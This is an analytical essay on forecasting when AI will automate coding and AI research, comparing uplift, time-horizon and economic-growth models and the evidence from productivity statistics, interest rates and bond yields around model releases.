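In August 2026 Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.25 doublings and takes about 21 months, until May 2028. The table changes these inputs:

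| Present uplift | Doubling time | Target uplift | Months from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 20 | 9 | May 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 | April 2030 |
| 2 | 10 months | 20 | 42 | Early 2030 |
| 2 | 5 months | 10 | 16 | December 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The wait is proportional to the doubling time, so a 20% error in the doubling time makes a 20% error in the wait. Errors in the present uplift matter less relative to their size, since halving the gain adds only one doubling, or five months here. But estimates of present uplift vary so widely that they cause the most uncertainty. Lowering the present uplift from 4 to 1.04 adds 31 months, while raising the target from 10 to 32 adds only nine.

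The low estimates, 1.04 to 1.2, come from METR's attempt to repeat its developer trial, which probably understated the benefit of AI. The high estimate of 4 is an average from a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026. METR (2026) thought an earlier survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, was weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is a judgement between these extremes.

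The doubling time is also uncertain. According to Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain (uplift minus one) therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or about one every two months. Claude Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's long-term trend, so the AI Futures Project recalculated as if the model had arrived when the trend would reach its level, and got a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

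If staff exaggerate the gain by the same proportion in every survey, the doubling time is still right. But if they exaggerate their speed by a factor of 1.4, as developers did in METR's 2025 trial, the true uplifts were about 0.9 and 2.9. An uplift of 0.9 means AI slowed people down, so the gain was negative and has no doubling time. A survey result close to 1 is therefore a poor starting point for measuring growth.

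The full model replaces the constant doubling time with a curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do. It also accounts for changes in computing power, staff numbers and AI's help with research. These make uplift grow faster as automation approaches.

### How the dates moved

The forecasts published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 were for a "superhuman coder", a somewhat stricter milestone than the Automated Coder. The models' medians were in 2027 and 2028. In episode 50 of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Lifland recalls that when they began writing the scenario, Kokotajlo's median for AI that could do essentially all human work was about 2027. His median was later by the time of publication, but moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting.

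The table follows the two authors' median dates for the Automated Coder since then:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2030 | Mid-2032 | A new model, with less help from AI before full automation |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Uplift and revenue used alongside time horizons |

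The December model gave much later dates than the one behind *AI 2027*. With Lifland's median inputs, the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from reducing the effect of AI on research before full automation. The old model had left out the increasing difficulty of finding improvements, and a bug had made the early speed-up too large. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff, the need for computing power to run experiments, and updated inputs each added a year.

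The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed part of this shift. Kokotajlo shortened his doubling time for the horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5, after METR changed its tasks and tested new models. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% horizon needed for automation from three years to one because he was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. With a four-month doubling time, that reduction removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months, from his forecast.

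In August the group gave these ranges:

| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo became slightly more confident after noticing that the three measures gave him almost the same date. He also considered how fast the world was moving through the *AI 2027* scenario. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, it was moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later nearer 75%.

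The agreement between the three methods is weaker support than it looks, because one person chose the inputs for all of them and each uses the same projection of AI capability. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, but they admit that they may have been biased towards their existing views.

### The November revision

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the forecasts more than any other evidence that year. According to METR's figures, Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, but without AI it would have been only 1.2 times the old pace. Lifland and colleagues use the ratio of 2 to 1.2, about 1.7, for AI's own effect on the pace.

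Such a large effect had looked very unlikely under their August model. Even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, it had less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026.

The group then used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Research taste, improving at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
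| Research speed-up gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures for how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Staff's own reports of labour uplift, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

Much of the spread in dates comes from whether a method lets AI keep speeding up its own development. The full model does, which is one reason it gives the earliest date. It also usually starts from a higher level of research taste, roughly that of a median human researcher in September 2026. Neither extending research taste at its recent pace nor extending the staff reports includes any further speed-up. Lifland and colleagues think the exponential curve for the staff reports may be too slow, though the reports may be too optimistic.

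The date given by the method that uses ECI points depends on when the speed-up began. If AI's help was negligible a year earlier, it must have grown very quickly to reach its present level, and the method gives July 2027. If the staff reports are right, AI was already helping a year earlier, so its help has grown more slowly and the method gives December 2027.

The full model produces thousands of simulated futures, each with inputs drawn from the authors' ranges. The group kept the simulations that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November and looked at when those simulations reached the Superhuman AI Researcher. The dates became later when the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because simulations that match both figures tend to have slower growth.

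This filtering treats METR's estimate as correct. It also relies on simulations that the authors had considered improbable, since fewer than 4% of those from Kokotajlo's August version have a speed-up that large. Lifland and colleagues infer that their model was wrong. They examined possible errors in its inputs and structure but reached no firm conclusion about the cause.

The estimate could also be too high. Suppose a forecaster who trusted the August model gave a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more. She thinks METR would report a speed-up that large 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. After reading the report, she should put the chance that it is real at 25%. If METR would wrongly report one only 2% of the time, the chance rises to 62%. How much she should change her estimate therefore depends on how reliable METR's assessment is, and the public can't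 see the best evidence behind it.

With Kokotajlo's August inputs, the uplift formula gives a coding uplift of only about 2.5 by mid-November, but Cotra estimated that METR's finding implied an uplift of about 10 for all of a researcher's work. Under the formula, uplift should have taken 16 months to rise from 2, its assumed value in August, to 10. Either uplift in August was much higher than 2, METR's estimate is too high, or Cotra's method of converting that estimate into labour exaggerates the effect.

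If coding uplift really was 10 in November, the formula puts automation in April 2027. If it was 5, the date is October 2027.

After weighing all the methods, all the forecasters in the November update expected the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo had given the Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, and warns that small changes in acceleration can move these dates dramatically.

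### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

The November forecasts again assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Until August, the group's documentation suggested that its forecasts allowed for government intervention, while some authors assumed there would be none. In August the group settled on forecasting what would happen if development went as fast as technically possible.

That differs from the chance of an event given that no slowdown happens, because fast progress makes a slowdown more likely. Imagine 100 possible futures. In 60 of them, AI could automate research in 2027 if nobody intervened. Governments or companies slow development in half of those 60, but in only four of the other 40. That leaves 66 futures with no slowdown, and AI automates research in 30 of them, or 45%. So the chance that AI automates research in 2027 is 60% if development goes as fast as possible, 45% given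 that no slowdown happens, and 30% overall.

A forecaster has to say which of these numbers she means and what would count as a substantial slowdown. Anthropic's 19-day withdrawal of two models in June 2026 probably wouldn't count, and a year-long pause clearly would. After a three-month pause in 2027, people could disagree about whether a missed forecast was wrong. The authors also call for a pause, which would make their prediction impossible to test if it happened.

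### titotal's critique

The most detailed criticism of the original curves is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist who uses the pseudonym titotal. One of the *AI 2027* curves started with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, and each doubling took 10% less time than the last. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, whether it starts at 15 minutes or at a nanosecond.

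titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that in 2022 AI research had gone at about 0.6 times its normal speed, as if AI had been holding researchers back. And in the model's second method, the authors fitted a curve to benchmark scores, but the code ignored the fit and used dates that they had chosen by hand.

The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. It blamed the model's strange results for past dates on a bug, and fixing that bug moved the median date nine months later. Lifland's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029 after the group fixed every problem that titotal and another critic raised, along with a few it found itself. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

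The group defended the superexponential curve by arguing that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also assume a longer first doubling time, because the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable AI already is. This answers the nanosecond example well, but it makes the forecast depend on a judgement about how much easier doublings get. Lifland's own written guesses about this suggested that the formula was too steep at short horizons.

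titotal's more general objection was that the data could not choose between curves. Two three-parameter curves fitted METR's results equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. Six plausible curves gave dates for superhuman coding that ranged from mid-2026 to never.

Later data have narrowed the range a little, because the two steepest curves predicted a horizon of six weeks in mid-2026 and no model has matched that. But the December 2025 revision supports titotal's point, because its authors say changes to the model moved their dates more than new evidence did. They reply that people have to make decisions about the future anyway, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

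### Unknown errors and bottlenecks

In December 2025, Lifland's model predicted the Automated Coder for late 2030, but he set his own median at mid-2032, mostly to allow explicitly for mistakes he hadn't found. Four months later, new evidence had moved his median to mid-2030, earlier than the model's original date. That doesn't prove the allowance was wrong, but unknown errors can make a forecast too late as well as too early. If METR's November estimate is correct, it revealed an error that had made the forecast too late, and he had allowed only for errors in the other direction.

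Part of his allowance was for training data, which are assumed in the model to improve in step with algorithms. If companies run short of useful examples of long projects, and AI-generated examples are a poor substitute, progress could slow even while computing power grows. Kokotajlo also thought it plausible that AI needs far more examples than people do, and that it struggles to keep learning on the job, but he wasn't sure it had to overcome either limit to speed up research dramatically.

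Halstead thought that poor judgement, meaning poor reasoning about what is true or a failure to do what people intend, might also limit an AI that was otherwise an excellent programmer. Poor judgement has presumably already reduced uplift, so the trend partly accounts for it. But if technical skill improves faster than judgement, the trend could flatten before it reaches 20. As evidence against this concern, he cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, though only on tasks with checkable answers.

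Kwa considers the extreme case in which coding is useless without a fixed amount of other work. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, even instant coding could at most double their output of code, because they would spend all their time on the other work. Anthropic's code output rose eightfold, so the bottleneck is not that strict, unless most of the extra code is of little use.

Reliability may matter more for replacing engineers than for helping them. On METR's curve, with the values used above, a model with a 40-hour horizon at 50% success has an eight-hour horizon at 80%, but only about 11 minutes at 99%. Raising the 99% horizon to eight hours would take 5.4 more doublings, or 19 months at the latest pace. This is a rough guide, because METR has little data on such high success rates and human engineers also make mistakes. Still, a company with no one to check the code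 might need a model with a much longer horizon than the usual figures suggest.

There is little sign so far that any of these limits is close. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating further over the next year. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not, as companies ran out of room to expand reinforcement learning. One year later, the slowdown hasn't appeared, though his forecast covers another year.

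### What release cadence adds

Release dates are still useful for correcting the other measures. METR's horizons for public models are usually plotted by release date, so a change in the lag between training and release changes the apparent growth rate. *AI 2027* mentions a rumour that OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after pre-training ended, while xAI took one month with Grok 3. It gives the shrinking lag as a reason to expect superexponential growth.

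titotal pointed out that it implies the opposite. If two models come out 24 months apart and the lag falls from seven months to one, their pre-training ended 30 months apart. A horizon that seems to double every four months then really doubles every five. Lifland agreed to drop the argument.

The Automated Coder is defined by what the leading company can do internally, so the lag also affects when outsiders learn that the milestone has passed. With a six-week lag, a forecast of May 2028 means that the public may not see the model until mid-June or later. Subtracting the lag is appropriate only for dates based on measures of public models. Anthropic's staff surveys already cover unreleased models, so subtracting the lag from a date based on them would correct for it twice.

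More frequent releases also make a change in the trend visible sooner. If the uplift gain doubles every five months, forecasters can measure it about five times per doubling at a company that releases a model every 29 days, and only once at a company that releases a model every five months. But any extra capability in those models already shows up in the horizon, uplift and revenue figures, so shorter intervals between releases give a forecaster who has extended those trends no reason to move the date again.

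## From automated coding to economic growth

Programmers' pay is such a small share of the economy's costs that free programming would, by itself, raise output by only a few percent. Forecasts of much faster growth assume that cheap software would also speed up research and help automate other work. Economists disagree about how large these indirect effects would be.

### The direct effect of cheaper software

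For small improvements, economists use a simple rule:

rise in total output ≈ share of costs × rise in productivity

If software labour makes up 2% of the economy's costs and programmers become 10% more productive, output rises by about 0.2%. Multiplying the cost share by the productivity gain doesn't work for large improvements. For a 20-fold rise in productivity, a gain of 1,900%, it gives a 38% rise in output, but programmers' share of costs would shrink long before output rose that much.

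The effect of a large improvement depends on how well software can replace other inputs, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of zero, software is useful only in fixed proportion to everything else, as a left shoe is to a right one. At 1, its share of costs stays the same however cheap it gets. Between the two, cheaper software takes a shrinking share of costs, and other inputs become the bottleneck. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the quantity of other inputs fixed, the formula is

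output = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / A)

Here s is software labour's original share of costs, A is the factor by which its productivity rises, and output starts at 1. If s is 2% and A is 20, the uplift target that the AI Futures Project uses for automated coding, output rises by 1.9%. If A is infinite, meaning programming is free and unlimited, output rises to 1 / 0.98, a gain of 2.0%. The further improvement adds very little because hospitals and factories still need nurses, machines and materials.

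The 2% is a round number. In May 2023, the United States had about 1.7 million software developers, earning about $138,000 a year on average, according to official wage statistics. Their pay came to about $230 billion, or 0.8% of that year's GDP. Benefits add roughly 40% to wages, which brings the share to about 1.2%. Including web developers and testers would raise the share a little. If developers spend 40% of their time writing code, coding alone is about 0.5% of GDP.

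The table shows how the gain depends on the elasticity:

| Elasticity of substitution | 20-fold productivity, 2% share | Unlimited productivity, 2% share | Unlimited productivity, 1.2% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 1.9% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.8 | 4.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| 0.9 | 5.2% | 20% | 11% |
| 1 | 6.2% | No limit | No limit |

The large figures near the bottom require improvements far greater than 20-fold. The calculation also assumes that displaced programmers stay idle. If they all found equally valuable work elsewhere, they would add a further gain roughly equal to their original share of costs, so a gain of 1.2% would become about 2.4%.

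These are one-time gains in the level of output. Suppose AI automates coding in May 2028, the date that Kokotajlo's August inputs gave, and businesses take five years to make full use of it. A gain of 1.2% to 2% would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth until 2033 and nothing after that.

### Faster research and wider automation

Cheap software could add more to economic growth by improving the technology that other industries use. A drug company with unlimited programmers could simulate far more molecules, and a small warehouse could afford custom software for its robots.

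Faster research doesn't necessarily make growth permanently faster. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate. Suppose technology normally improves by 1% a year. If AI doubled research effort once, on top of its usual growth, technology would eventually gain an extra 13 years of normal progress, or about 14%, and its growth would then return to 1% a year.

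In the same simple model, sustaining growth of 2% a year requires research effort to double every six and a half years, and sustaining growth of about 13% requires it to double every year. No country could train researchers that fast. But the world's AI computing power has been more than doubling each year, so if AI could replace researchers, research effort might grow at a similar rate.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, cite work on how much computer vision research relies on capital, such as computers, compared with scientists' labour. If all research relied on capital as much, long-run growth would be three to eight times as fast.

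The formula for software can also estimate how automating other work would affect output. With an elasticity of 0.5, making 20% of all tasks free raises output by 25%, making half free doubles it, and making 90% free multiplies it by ten. If the automated share rose from 2% to 50% over ten years, output would grow by about 7% a year. If it then rose to 90% over the next ten, growth would be about 17% a year. Most of the gain comes late, when few bottlenecks remain. All these figures would be higher if displaced workers moved into the remaining tasks.

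For growth to accelerate and stay fast, AI's contribution to research has to increase faster than ideas get harder to find. AI also has to take over a growing share of other tasks, many of them physical. An AI that writes perfect code but can't run a laboratory or build a house would leave large bottlenecks. Even with perfect robots, running drug trials and building power stations would take time.

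### What economists' models predict

The best-known low estimate of AI's effect on productivity comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. He applied the cost-share rule to the whole economy. About 20% of work, weighted by pay, was exposed to AI, and he assumed that companies would find it profitable to automate 23% of that within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. Based on experiments with early AI tools, he estimated that total costs on those tasks would fall by about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade. He thought this was probably too high because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn.

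The estimate reflects the tools of 2023. If companies automated all the exposed work and saved twice as much on each task, the same calculation would give 5.7% over ten years. That is nearly nine times the original estimate, but only about half a percentage point a year. More capable AI would expose more work to automation. The method also leaves out any speed-up of research, so it can't test the indirect route.

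Epoch AI's GATE model makes nearly the opposite assumptions. In the model, investment buys computing power, enough effective compute automates every task, and the extra output funds more investment. In many of its scenarios, growth reaches rates that no large economy has sustained.

If machines can do all work, doubling the number of machines doubles output, because no other input limits it. Suppose society invests 40% of its output and a tenth of its machines wear out each year. If it takes $3 of machines to produce $1 of output a year, the stock of machines grows by 0.4 / 3 − 0.1, or about 3% a year. If it takes only $1 of machines, growth is 0.4 − 0.1, or 30% a year. Explosive growth therefore requires machines that can do all work and are also very productive for their cost.

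Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, emphasises that output depends most on the tasks that improve slowest, which he calls weak links. *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, his paper with Christopher Tonetti, models machines gradually automating both ordinary work and research, and fits the model to the history of American automation. In the model, growth accelerates slowly. Output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060. The extra growth averages about 0.3 percentage points a year until 2040 and 0.7 points a year from then until 2060.

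GATE and the weak-links model differ mainly in how soon machines can do the hardest tasks. Jones and Tonetti rely on past automation, which is a fair guide if AI spreads from task to task as earlier machines did, but a poor one if a single technology becomes able to do nearly everything within a few years, as the November forecasts from the AI Futures Project imply.

Chow and colleagues cite a survey in which the median AI researcher expected human-level AI before 2050, while the median economist expected it after 2070. In another survey, from 2023, 64% of European economists chose the answer that AI would raise global growth to between 4% and 6% over the next decade, and the other 36% expected no change. Many of the 64% commented that the increase would be smaller than the answer suggested. Both surveys predate the coding agents of 2026.

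Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think changes in people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. In the example above, a 2% gain adds 0.4 percentage points a year if it spreads over five years, but only 0.1 a year if it takes 20. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on work that a computer can check and on open-ended work.

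Their argument is strongest where AI has to fit into existing organisations. A hospital can't change how it treats patients until doctors, insurers and regulators agree, however cheap software becomes. New companies that use AI from the start can avoid some of these delays, and an AI that could manage a reorganisation would shorten others.

### Growth from building and growth from use

The US economy grew unusually fast in the third quarter of 2026. GDP rose at an annual rate of 4.3%, up from 2.2% in the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The first estimate for the third quarter was 3.4%. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, reports that forecasts based on incoming data put fourth-quarter growth at 2.9%.

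Part of the third-quarter growth came from building AI infrastructure. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that, in the first estimate, investment in computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% and spending on software at 9.6%. Consumer spending also grew by 3.8%, so AI was not the only cause.

Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses it. Imported equipment adds much less than its price, because GDP covers only domestic production. If a company buys $10 billion of servers and $7 billion of that goes to foreign suppliers, investment rises by $10 billion, imports rise by $7 billion, and GDP rises by $3 billion. Rainey reports that a surge in imports of chips and other AI-related goods held back growth that quarter.

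Core GDP, one measure of demand that Chinn follows, counts private purchases in the United States without subtracting imports. It grew by 5.8%, but it can overstate how fast American production is growing because it would include the whole $10 billion of servers in the example.

AI investment adds to GDP growth only while it keeps rising. Suppose it equals 3% of GDP and is all spent on domestic production. If it rises by a third, it adds one percentage point to growth. If it then stays at the higher level, it adds nothing the next year, and if it returns to the old level, it subtracts about a point. A fall in investment after the market losses of autumn 2026 could therefore slow GDP growth even while AI was making workers more productive.

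Growth from using AI should appear in productivity, or output per hour worked. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, has the latest figures for American businesses outside farming:

| Period | Productivity growth, annual rate |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026, first estimate | 3.6% |
| Third quarter of 2026, revised | 4.9% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
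| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |

The 4.9% is the highest quarterly figure since 2020, but quarterly figures vary a lot. The 2.4% growth over the past year is a better guide, and it is close to the average since 1947. Growth has been 0.8 percentage points faster since 2019 than in the 12 years before, but the faster period began three years before ChatGPT and includes the pandemic, so AI can't explain all of the difference.

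The direct effect of automated coding would be hard to see in these numbers because it would add perhaps 0.2 to 0.4 points a year, and the revision between November and December raised estimated growth over the past year by a similar amount, from 2.1% to 2.4%. An acceleration to 7% a year would be obvious within a few quarters, but the yearly figures show nothing like that.

Productivity figures also mix the effects of using AI with those of building it. Output per hour includes the output of people who build data centres, and it rises when companies give each worker more equipment, even if the equipment is no better. Total factor productivity corrects for the extra equipment, but the official figures are annual. Productivity figures also leave out benefits that nobody pays for, such as free answers from a chatbot.

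### Why fast growth should raise interest rates

Chow and colleagues argue that if investors expect an economic boom, long-term real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation) should reflect this before the boom appears in the statistics. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge higher rates. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save, so that belief should push rates up too.

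The standard formula, known as the Ramsey rule, is

r = ρ + g / σ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ measures how much people prefer having things sooner, g is the growth of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to shift consumption between years. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% per person gives a real rate of 2%. Growth of 30%, which Chow and colleagues use to define transformative AI, gives a real rate of 31%. If σ is 2, 30% growth gives a real rate of 16%.

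Chow and colleagues first published the argument in January 2023, when real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. Their later paper tests the link between rates and growth using inflation-linked bonds and surveys of professional forecasters from 89 countries. It finds that real rates are higher where and when people expect faster growth. But expected growth has not reached 30% in any country in modern data, so applying the result to AI requires a large extrapolation.

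Low rates are much better evidence against near-certainty than against a substantial chance. Suppose investors think consumption will grow by 1% a year for ten years and then either continue at 1% or jump to 30% a year for the following 20. Using the same values for ρ and σ, the real yield on a 30-year bond should be:

| Chance of the jump to 30% growth | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
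| 10% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 4.4% |
| 90% | 9.9% |
| 100% | 20.7% |

The bond's yield rises slowly at first as explosive growth becomes more likely, because the bond is worth most to people if growth stays slow. They would then be about 150 times poorer than with explosive growth, so an extra dollar would matter far more to them. A 10% chance of explosive growth would move the yield by less than half a percentage point, and ordinary economic news can move it that much too.

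Other forces move long-term rates by much more than that. Rachel (2025), in *What Next for r\*?*, estimates that changes in the supply of capital, and to a lesser extent in the demand for it, lowered the natural rate of interest in advanced economies by about five percentage points over half a century. A forecaster would have to separate the effect of AI from the effects of all these forces before inferring a growth forecast from the level of rates.

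Growth may also not raise interest rates. Chow and colleagues note that if AI brings desirable new goods, people may value an extra dollar in the future as much as they do now, even if they are richer by then. The same is true if people care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbours'. And if AI makes the future more uncertain, people may save more as a precaution.

Two models by the economist Caleb Maresca give opposite results for interest rates. In Maresca (2025), *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, people expect wealth to determine who controls AI labour, and interest rates rise well before the technology arrives. In his later model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The later model divides people into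 groups instead of treating society as one average person. If the people who buy safe bonds expect AI to take their jobs, they save more even as the economy booms.

### Bond yields around model releases

A change in bond yields when a new model comes out should be easier to connect to AI than the overall level of interest rates. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) measured yields on ordinary and inflation-linked US government bonds from six weeks before each model release to six weeks after. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

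Bond yields fell around AI model releases. The average decline exceeded 0.1 percentage points for some bonds and lasted for the full six weeks after release. Most of the decline seems to have begun 10 to 15 trading days before release, perhaps because some outsiders already had access to the models.

To see whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi picked random dates 5,000 times, keeping the number in each year the same, and repeated the analysis. They also divided the releases using the Metaculus forecast for general AI. Around 17 releases the median moved earlier, which they treated as good news about AI progress, and around 13 it moved later. The table gives the probability of a change at least as large as the real one if releases had no effect, after correcting for the number of bonds they tested:

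| Releases | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 4% | 13% |
| 17 with an earlier Metaculus date | 0.7% | 4% |
| 13 with a later Metaculus date | 98% | 74% |

The declines in yields are therefore concentrated around releases that made forecasters expect AI sooner. Yields still fell when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any three releases, controlled for other economic news, or looked at 2023, 2024 and 2025 separately. An earlier version of the paper, covering only 2023 and 2024, also found falling yields.

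A stricter test, which allows for one company's release prompting another's, gave weaker results. For all releases, the probability was 8% for the shorter period and 15% for the longer one. This test had to leave out releases after early July 2025, which reduced its power.

Frequent releases make such studies difficult because the periods studied overlap. Sixteen of the 30 release dates fell in 2025, and each window included 30 trading days on either side of the release, so an average trading day that year fell within about four windows. Andrews and Farboodi used a regression to divide each day's change among the releases, but this fully solves the problem only if every release has the same effect. With major releases every few weeks, as in 2026, almost every day would fall within several windows.

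### Why yields might fall

The simplest interpretation is that investors became more pessimistic about growth or less worried about extinction. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that each release would have lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or about 1.5 points across all 30 releases. That is most of the usual US growth per person, and such a drop would be a surprising response to better AI.

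Alternatively, each release would have lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme event by about 0.1 percentage points, or 2.9 points in total. An extreme event means either human extinction or such abundance that money stops mattering. Since a probability can't fall below zero, their estimate in late 2022 would have had to be at least 2.9% a year. At a constant rate, that is nearly a 60% chance within 30 years, which few investors can have believed.

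Another reason to doubt this explanation is that ordinary long-term bonds gained value relative to inflation-linked ones. An extreme event would make both equally worthless, so a change in its probability should move their prices in the same proportion. Something else must have changed too, possibly expected inflation.

Other explanations are compatible with investors expecting faster growth. In Maresca's later model, AI moves income towards owners of risky assets, and everyone else buys safe bonds. The economist Ricardo Caballero suggests that AI enriches wealthy people who save most of what they gain, and that their extra savings push rates down. The share of American business output that goes to workers fell to 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since BLS records began in 1947. This fall fits both explanations, although the share had been falling long before ChatGPT.

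If AI news makes shareholders richer, share prices should rise around model releases. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear movement in the S&P 500 or Nvidia's shares. This counts against both explanations, but not decisively, because OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares and the gains may have gone to their private owners.

Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) propose in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that AI makes government debt safer. Faster growth would bring in more tax, so investors would accept lower interest from the US government. If so, insurance against a government default should also get cheaper around model releases. Andrews and Farboodi found no consistent change in the price of five-year insurance, although five-year yields fell.

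Investors may respond to who profits from a model as well as to how capable it is. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) compares releases of open models, whose weights anyone can download, with releases of closed models, whose weights companies keep private. Yields fell around closed releases and rose around open ones. Open models spread the benefits more widely, so this pattern fits the explanations based on inequality better than the idea that all AI progress lowers expected growth. But splitting the releases this way leaves even fewer in each group.

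None of these explanations accounts for why yields fell on good news but didn't rise on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news wasn't really bad. Metaculus forecasters also estimate the probability that human-level AI will exist before 2040. That probability rose by an average of 0.5 points even around the 13 releases that moved the general AI date later, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17. But nearly all of that movement happened in 2022 and 2023, because the forecast was already above 95% by late 2023.

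The bond study is therefore decent evidence that investors respond to AI news, but it can't show whether they expect faster growth. Investment by technology companies is clearer evidence of such expectations. Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2026 model by Wachter and Wachter in which the companies' spending and the industry's forecasts imply high expected GDP growth, though with great uncertainty. But the spending and the forecasts are not independent evidence.

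### A forecasting question about growth

Metaculus forecasters predict explosive growth directly by estimating the year in which the world's real GDP will first exceed 130% of its highest level in any previous year. Because the comparison is with the previous peak instead of the year before, a recovery from a deep recession would not count.

Only 144 people had made forecasts on this question by June 2026, compared with more than 1,900 on the general AI question, and Andrews and Farboodi considered that too few to use in their study. The threshold is also so high that the question doesn't cover most of the outcomes economists debate. World growth of 10% a year would be about three times the usual rate and would double output roughly every seven years, but it would not be enough to resolve the question.

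## Combining the evidence and checking past forecasts

Model releases, investment and market prices each give a forecaster some reason to change her estimate, but the reasons overlap. Under Bayes' rule, each new signal multiplies the odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing a signal if the event will happen, divided by the chance of seeing it if the event won't. Suppose a forecaster starts with even odds that AI will automate coding by some date, then sees three signals, each of which would double the odds on its own (a likelihood ratio of 2). If the signals are independent, the odds rise to 8 to 1, or a probability of 89%. If all three reflect the same fact, the odds should double only once, to 2 to 1, or 67%.

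### Signals that partly overlap

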